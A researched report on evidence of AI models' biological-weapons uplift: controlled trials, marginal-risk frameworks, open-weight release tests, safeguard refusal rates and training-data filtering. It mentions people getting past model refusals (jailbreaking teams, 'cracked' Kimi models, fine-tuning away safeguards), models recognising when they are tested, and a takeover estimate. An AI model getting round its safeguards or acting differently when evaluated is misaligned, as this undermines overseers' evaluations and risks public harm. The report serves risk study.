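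*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers could report risk against both. The fixed baseline would show a gradual rise in risk, and the moving one would show what a particular release added. Regulators could also set an absolute limit, as they do in some other industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear plants, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable however other plants perform. Such a risk is much harder to estimate for bioterrorism than for a reactor.

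### Irreversible releases and later models

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus among experts on the framework's central idea, that the risks of openness should be judged by comparison with existing alternatives.

That comparison is poorly suited to releases that nobody can undo. A developer makes it on the day of release, but other people may later fine-tune the model or find better ways of using it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, and proposes setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new one. A new comparison would help defenders and anyone planning the next release, but if it showed a higher risk, the developer of an open model could only warn people.

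Releasing model weights is irreversible, which is a reason to wait when better evidence is coming, though waiting delays the benefits of openness. The argument is much stronger if its supporters say what evidence would end the wait, since otherwise it would justify waiting indefinitely.

A more serious limitation is that results for Llama 2 are weak evidence about later models. Kapoor and colleagues recognised that the risk would change as models improved, and intended researchers to repeat the analysis. Developers who repeat it before each release do not have to rely on old results, but few seem to do this well. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools, and that testing has become harder because advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

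Open models also help defenders, which is why the framework has a step for new defences. Kapoor and colleagues' best examples come from computer security, where they judged the marginal risk low partly because they expected defenders to keep better access to tools that find software flaws. Their paper offers no comparable example for biology, where Amodei later pointed out how slowly vaccines reach people. Defensive work counts in favour of publishing weights only if it needs open weights. A vaccine laboratory can often use a closed service under its own name, which a terrorist would prefer not to do. Open weights may make a real difference to laboratories with confidential data or little money, but nobody in this exchange measured the difference.

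### A review of the biological evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and 12 colleagues presented at a conference in June 2025, followed up on the question Kapoor and colleagues had examined. Kapoor and Bommasani were among the 12, so the paper is not an independent check on the earlier conclusion. The group reviewed published studies on two possible dangers: that language models would help people find information and plan an attack, and that specialised AI tools would help them design more harmful agents.

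The review concluded that the available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access. It relied mainly on four studies of planning and information, three of which made that comparison. It stated that all three found a non-significant increase. This slightly overstates the findings, because the review's own table records that Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without making clear whether the result was statistically significant. The same contractor, Casagrande's firm Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies.

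The reviewers thought the design tools were dangerous mostly when used by states and other sophisticated users. The tools often performed poorly outside simulations, good training data was scarce, and users still had to make the agent in a laboratory.

Their most useful criticism was that no empirical study they knew of connected better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack. They wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain from information to harm. Studies that ended with a plan on paper could neither show nor rule out that better plans would lead to more attacks, which weakens confident claims on both sides.

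The reviewers called biological harm from AI a future risk, not an immediate threat, based on studies that had tested models of the GPT-4 generation. They drew no conclusion about future models and wrote that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible". By the time of the conference, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

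### From test results to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much it would matter if a later model passed such a threshold. He considered one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His method is similar to the invented example above, but with more stages and an attempt at real figures. GovAI published the report, and Righetti had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

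Righetti estimated six quantities:

- how many people have the necessary resources;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
- what share could do so without being caught or otherwise stopped;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack would be to start an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

He made separate estimates for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He drew on past cases, surveys, comparisons with other fields and interviews with experts, but many of the final numbers are his own judgement.

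He then supposed that AI passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it would have to raise the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, for instance from 1% to 11%. It would also have to help such people write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rated satisfactory. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic of this kind would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

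On Righetti's central estimates, biologists with doctorates account for roughly three quarters of the present risk, although they are a tiny fraction of the people in the model. After AI passes the tests, science graduates would account for about 60%. He also assumed that an easier task would tempt twice as many graduates and others to try, which a laboratory trial could not check because it could measure the increase in skill but not in willingness. Without that assumption, the annual chance would instead rise to between 0.7% and 0.8%.

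Righetti's 90% range for deaths after AI passes the tests runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The figure of 14,000 is the median of his simulations. The average would be several times higher, because the range extends much further above the median than below it. Six subject experts, including Casagrande, and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their combined median rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000, but the experts' median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, and some individual ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which probably drew their estimates closer to his.

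None of this shows that any existing model has passed the tests. The figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year is also not an estimate of the marginal risk of open weights, because Righetti compared a world with unprotected AI of this kind to a world without it. The figure applies to open release only if closed models have safeguards that work and nobody else has already published an equally capable model. He also left out larger groups, states and diseases that don't spread. He thought risks of this size called for action but not overreaction, and compared the right response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He suggested measures including removing dangerous material from training data and limiting who can use certain capabilities.

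### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* was written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4. It estimates that publishing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published such models and closed models had high-quality safeguards.

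The estimate starts from Covid-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people, and assumes that open release would raise the annual chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year, so an estimate of 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of even deadlier pandemics. The post does mention that pandemic deaths are concentrated in a few extreme cases, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others. It acknowledges that the estimate is quite uncertain and depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

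This estimate is fairly close to Righetti's, although it looks far more alarming. He expected a larger increase in probability, about 0.9 percentage points, and a much smaller epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths. Multiplying these gives about 22,000 deaths a year, not far from the 30,000 implied by the post's minimum. The agreement only modestly supports either estimate, since both depend on guesses about how many people would try.

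The post's author would not campaign against releasing such models, and advised others who worry most about humans losing control of AI not to do so either. The author put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thought open weights would reduce it by letting outside researchers study capable models and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. The author thought these benefits probably outweighed even 100,000 deaths a year, but were too uncertain to justify campaigning for release, which would mean accepting "a large tax in blood". The author expected to change position once models could greatly speed up AI research, replicate themselves without help, or accelerate the development of new biological weapons.

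One commenter thought the estimate was too high, because terrorists already have many destructive options that need no biology and rarely use them, which suggests that few people want to kill on that scale. Another thought that 0.1% was too low. A third questioned how much open release benefits safety research, because safety researchers had made little use of the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If that is right, developers could publish the smaller models and withhold the most capable ones without much harm to safety research.

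The post also argued for removing virology from the training data of open models and for much stricter screening of DNA orders and customers. The author guessed that removing virology might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and thought that screening could eliminate most of the risk at the level of capability under discussion. Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended looking for safeguards at the screening stage, although they started from the view that nobody had yet shown the risk to be significant.

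## Controlled trials of whether models help

The hackathon's organisers had hoped that RAND would soon supply the comparison their own study lacked. RAND published an interim report in October 2023, but its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, went little further than the earlier demonstrations. RAND reported that language models could produce concerning text, but left whether this would help an attacker to future research. RAND published its results in January 2024, and OpenAI released its own trial the same month.

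### RAND's teams of planners

The RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared teams that planned an attack with and without a language model. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two models from summer 2023, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models, so the teams were not novices.

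Four biologists scored the plans for biological feasibility and four security specialists scored them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a high operational score could not easily make up for a very low biological one.

Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models were not capable of helping to plan a biological attack, and that their troubling answers generally matched what was already on the internet.

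Twelve teams are too few to support such a firm conclusion. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would have moved the average plan from the range RAND called untenable to the one it called problematic.

The results of three extra teams depended heavily on their members. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, although both had a model. A team skilled at getting past safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all, which RAND credited more to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature than to the model. That score is somewhat inflated, because only four experts graded the plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores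 by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues judged that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model. With so few teams, differences in make-up can easily hide a real effect of the model or create the appearance of one.

The models' safeguards also affected the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, but it was slow and its users had to check its answers. RAND measured how much two models helped with their safeguards in place, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't have to accept refusals.

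### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which people worked alone. Fifty participants had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 had taken at least one university course in the subject. A random half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked on five written tasks in sessions of up to five hours, with one task for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, designed the tasks, and its graders did not know who had used the model.

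On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. The differences in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make people faster, and none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and said that step-by-step methods were easier to find online than it had expected.

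The experts' larger gain is hard to interpret because they used a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model rarely refused. If the difference in refusals explains the larger gain, the experts' figure is the better guide to what an equally capable open-weight model would add.

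### Opposite readings of the same result

*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, called the additional risk in OpenAI's trial negligible and the evidence "a welcome antidote" to unfounded fears. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the same figures should leave people more worried, as he wrote in *When looked at carefully*.

Much of the disagreement concerned a statistical correction. When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in 20, so researchers who run many tests should expect a few. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result has to pass at 0.5%. OpenAI had compared its groups on several measures, tasks and levels of expertise, and no difference was significant after the correction. It disclosed in a footnote that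 the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

Marcus argued that the correction was wrong because the study had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate. He had a good point, since OpenAI itself wrote that standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in a warning system a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. But choosing the most important test after seeing the data is also risky. Marcus asked for the study to be repeated with more experts and one test registered in advance.

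His other arguments were weaker. He noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, against one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to it about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so having stronger experts in the GPT-4 group by chance could have raised all five scores.

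The trial's size limits both readings. With 25 people in each group and no correction for multiple comparisons, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is so large that the average person with a model outscores nearly four in five people without one. An equal chance of detecting an effect half that size requires about four times as many people. A non-significant result from a trial this small can therefore be evidence against a very large effect, but it can't show whether a smaller one exists.

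Some readers recognised the limits of these results at the time. The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* had an overconfident title, but it explained that the trial could not detect small effects and concluded only that current models had no strong one. Readers also did not always interpret the trials according to their side of the dispute. Someone who had earlier shared claims about the danger wrote *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* for an effective altruism forum, partly because publicising a negative result seemed important.

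Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their conclusions, since neither tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He added that the differences they found between participants with and without a model could have been statistically significant with many more participants. This supports the concern that models help only in the case of OpenAI's trial. RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model, so the same difference in a large enough sample would have suggested that models hindered them.

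### Written plans with newer models

When Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had more direct evidence than the expert judgements Amodei had taken to the Senate. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

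The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. Opus 4 raised the average score by a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic had decided that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of five would create significant additional risk. The result was below both thresholds, but close enough to the lower one that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of help. Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model over three days and saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process.

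A ratio of scores is an awkward measure of danger because it depends so much on the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a factor of four, below the level that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. If the control group had scored 10%, the same 38-point gain would have given a factor of 4.8. The absolute quality of the plans also matters, and every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude.

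Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these trials as an update to RAND's, on the grounds that models had improved substantially since 2023. That improvement probably explains part of the difference in results, but RAND's teams also included people with experience in biology, had seven weeks, and used models that often refused to help, all of which could have reduced the benefit of having a model. A closer comparison is with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had raised scores by a factor of 1.53 on the same grading scheme.

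Few developers had run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The other six included Meta and DeepSeek, whose models anyone could download.

Researchers from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI found a larger advantage on a wider range of computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between several leading models and the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had technical training but were new to biology, did longer programming tasks either with models or with only the internet. Across eight sets of problems, novices with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

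The cohort without scientific training was small, and participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort. But the interval is far from 1, which would mean no effect. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

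Anthropic later tested people with much more training. It reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it gave biologists with doctorates, but no weapons expertise, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 kinds of error, each of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, while Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was fewer than 1.8. Their protocols were significantly better than those of the six who had only the internet, but none was complete.

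Ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while another ten using the older Opus 4.5 under slightly different conditions averaged 5.6. With groups this small, a difference of one error is weak evidence of which model is better. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors in five runs without a human, so the biologists' training seems to have added little.

In another exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. The exercise had no control group, so it tested whether people with the model could reach a dangerous standard, not how much the model contributed.

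### Novices at the bench

Anthropic ran its first laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic protocols. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but noted that even participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. The trial was too small to settle either question, and the company co-sponsored a larger one.

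The non-profit Active Site ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which works on pandemic prevention, funded it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

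Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, using a harmless virus, that together modelled how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols or technical instruction. Assessors did not know which participants had used a model. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

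Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the success rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. More participants would have helped, but so would easier tasks or more time, because it is hard to measure a difference between groups when nearly everyone fails.

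Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had based his estimate of epidemic deaths on a gain of ten percentage points among science graduates. The trial's figures are compatible with anything from about ten points worse to seven points better, which counts against a ten-point gain from the models of mid-2025. However, participants did simplified, separate tasks and did not have to obtain their own materials.

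Models seem to have helped with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of participants with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. People with models also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have had no effect, and a very large effect is unlikely.

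In the chat logs, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, which may explain why the advantage was so small. People with models submitted their first orders for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show sterile technique. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

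The participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model work out what was wrong with them. But people who used models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools and more practised users could change the result.

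### A virology test and expert forecasts

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in spring 2025. Its questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments, and they often include an image. Test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists. The experts, who answered questions in their own specialities, averaged 22.1%. Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%.

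On these questions, models did better than virologists who could search the web, which suggests that models do more than repeat what a search engine would find. The result also suggests that models can supply much of what Jefferson and colleagues called weak tacit knowledge, or unwritten practical tips. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't keep so many separate pieces of information in mind without years of experience to connect them.

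But a high score shows only how good a model's advice can be when an expert has already described the problem, not what a beginner will achieve with it. A novice may not know which detail of a failed experiment to mention, or may follow a wrong answer that a virologist would reject. Participants in Active Site's trial had o3 and similar models for eight weeks, and very few produced the virus. The virology test is still useful for tracking progress. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this field, and names the virology test as an exception.

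The Forecasting Research Institute took another indirect approach and surveyed people about the epidemic risk they expected. Forecasters can consider things that no trial measures, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how many the police would stop. Their forecasts can help a government that has to act before better data exist. But the forecasts are informed opinion, and forecasters rely on the same trials and test scores as everyone else, so their agreement does not independently confirm that models help.

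Epidemics are too rare to test such forecasts, but the laboratory trial allowed a small check on a related prediction. In a companion study, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. They overestimated the novices' success in both groups, and the large benefit they expected from models did not appear. With only nine successes, the trial is a limited test, but it is a reason to be cautious about confident forecasts of what novices will do with a model.

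### Whether models add anything to web search

In 2023 sceptics said that language models added nothing or almost nothing to what people could find through Google. The trials neither confirmed nor refuted this for that year's models. RAND found no benefit for teams of planners, while OpenAI found that a model that rarely refused requests probably gave trained biologists a small benefit. Neither trial tested enough complete beginners to show much about the effect on them.

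The claim is wrong about written work done with the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Novices and biologists with doctorates who used those models planned better, answered biological questions more accurately and wrote better protocols than those with only the internet. Each trial was small, and Anthropic ran several of them on its own products, but the study by Scale AI and SecureBio also found the advantage.

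The claim holds up better in the laboratory. "Nothing" is probably too strong even there, given how much further people with models got, but nobody has shown that models help novices complete the whole sequence of tasks. Recent models satisfy one of 1a3orn's two conditions for restricting open models, the substitution principle, because they provide help that people can't easily get from a search engine. They may not satisfy the other, the blocker principle, because Active Site's trial suggests that other obstacles remained for most novices even with that help.

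That may be less true of people who already have laboratory skills. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A trained biologist can recognise a model's mistakes and carry out its better suggestions. But the trials with biologists ended with written protocols, so they don't show how much a model would help a biologist in the laboratory.

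Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its modest results may not apply to the more capable models developed since. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the biology capabilities of models in this class posed "a substantial risk of uplift". It gave the public a version that blocks high-risk biology and offered the version without those blocks only to a small number of trusted partners. Written tests may understate what such models can do. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, estimated that the human competitors in one design task had two to ten times the model's resources.

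## Tests of open-weight models released since 2023

People who warned about open weights in 2023 expected developers to publish models far more capable than Llama 2, and expected those models to help people make biological weapons. The models' capability is now fairly easy to check because anyone can test them, but it is harder to check whether they help people make weapons, since most of the human trials used closed models and tests of open ones usually measure written answers or refusals.

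### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, scores 143. Two months later the Chinese company Alibaba published a Qwen3 model that scores 146. In April 2026 Moonshot, also Chinese, published Kimi K2.6, which scores 152, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the open models were not necessarily better. But people could download a model with roughly the same general ability as Claude Opus 4 within about two months of its release, so the warnings of 2023 were right on this point.

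How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies with the subject. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks, and in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar estimate for cyberattacks.

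| Measured by | Subject | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyberattacks | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Cyberattacks | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

There is less evidence on how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. SecureBio's post *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* states that closed models are only around four months ahead, but this seems to be a figure for general capability, since the paper behind the post, *BioTIER* (2026), cites Epoch AI's comparison. In June 2026 SecureBio launched a separate index of biological capability, built by the same method as Epoch AI's. Its announcement reported that the leading models had overtaken human experts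 and were still improving, but did not estimate how far behind open models were.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, with the company's biological filters switched off. It scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also closed, had outscored all the experts. Three biologists who spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 found that it usually withheld practical details. They thought that this would limit its value to novices, but that its high-level advice could still help experienced people.

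If open models trail by four months in biology too, one equal to GPT-5.5 would be expected in August 2026, or in November if the lag is seven months. These dates are extrapolated from other subjects, and a developer can choose training data that makes a model weaker in biology than its general scores suggest.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much biological capability a determined attacker could get from the model. Seger and colleagues had called for this kind of test in 2023, asking developers to assess what a model could do after other people had modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. They then compared this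 version with closed and open-weight models.

The strengthened gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released nearly four months earlier. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level of biological capability at which its rules require stronger safeguards. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available from other open-weight models, but it did not advance it substantially. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

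OpenAI's comparison was much better evidence than the Llama 2 hackathon because it tested gpt-oss directly against the alternatives an attacker would have. It also gives a rare indication of how far open models lagged behind closed ones in biology. If gpt-oss was at least level with the best open models and still could not match o3, the lag was nearly four months or more.

The result is less reassuring if OpenAI underestimated how dangerous o3 was, since it shows only that the new model was weaker than o3. o3 had outscored most expert virologists on the virology test. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* estimates in a footnote that there is perhaps a 35% chance that o3 could substantially help amateurs if someone drew out its full abilities.

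The study could also use only the training methods and tools of mid-2025, so its worst-case estimate may prove too low as these improve. But few attackers could match the skill and computing power of OpenAI's researchers, so the estimate was probably too high for most people.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and other newer models

In February 2025, Amodei said on the ChinaTalk podcast that Anthropic had tested whether models would produce rare information about biological weapons. He said the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models had just drawn worldwide attention, had done worse than practically any other because it had no blocks against producing it. He did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet, but said they might soon be. Anthropic did not publish the test, so outsiders again could not check its findings.

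A later test by SecureBio, BioTIER, showed that weak safeguards were common among open models. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts by hand. 249 were requests for the most hazardous information, which SecureBio thinks models should refuse to give anyone. Another 149 concerned research that could be misused, and SecureBio would let models answer these only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 were harmless. SecureBio put the prompts to 52 models from ten developers. The model that refused most often rejected almost all the dangerous prompts, while every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

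The cautious models still answered most of the harmless prompts. Almost every model answered nearly all of them, and the lowest score was 75%. Open developers could therefore train their models to refuse many more dangerous requests without making them much less useful. The added refusals would mainly affect casual users and people who use an open model through a hosting company.

SecureBio also found that closed models' refusal rates changed over time. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter to its service, and the model still answered harmless questions as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse. The developer of a closed model can therefore strengthen safeguards for all users, as Google did, but can also weaken them, deliberately or not.

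*Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (September 2026) reported that testers had got Moonshot's models to give advice about biological weapons. Like Harris's 2023 demonstration, the tests provided evidence about the models' safeguards but did not show whether the advice would have worked.

Governments have published less about biology. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. These results are a poor substitute for a biological assessment,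 because the gap between a model and its rivals can be much smaller or larger in biology than in cyberattacks.

Developers have done most of the published biological testing of their own open models, usually by comparing them with other open models. Meta tested Code World Model on written biology tests, including the virology test, and on private tests closer to actual misuse. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model consistently scored at or below the level of Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b and an Alibaba Qwen model. Meta concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe.

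The American company Reflection used the same approach in November 2026 for its first open-weight model, Beam. It ran knowledge tests, SecureBio's refusal prompts and longer computer-based tasks on Beam and 12 other open models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and gpt-oss-120b, and repeated each test three times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which Reflection defines as no material change in the balance between attack and defence, and no material growth in threats, relative to comparable open-weight models.

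Under that definition, a model could be dangerous and still receive the rating if the others were equally dangerous. The baseline had also moved, because Meta and Reflection both compared their models with gpt-oss, which OpenAI had compared with earlier Chinese models. None of these comparisons measures how much the releases together have raised the risk since 2023.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

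*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the proposal from Esvelt's classroom exercise that developers should leave the most dangerous research out of a model's training data. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, they first used automatic filters to remove documents about biology that could be misused. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a stand-in for knowledge of actual weapons. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

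They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million word pieces of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models remained substantially resistant after up to 10,000 steps. The results suggest that Gopal and colleagues were too pessimistic about filtering, at least for small models, when they claimed that people could undo any safeguard on future models, however robust.

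But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it along with a question, as a search tool might. This is a serious limit on filtering, because both sides in 2023 agreed that much of the hazardous information was already public. Someone who has found the right papers can ask a filtered model to explain them. Filtering should help more with the unwritten tips and scattered facts that a user would not know to look for, although a model with a good search tool may find some of those too.

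It is also uncertain how well the method works on larger models. Meta's biggest open model has more than 100 times as many weights as the ones in this experiment, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Wei and 12 co-authors (2025) studied filtering in an open model trained on genetic sequences instead of text, and found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge. Their result does not apply directly to chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that filtering always lasts.

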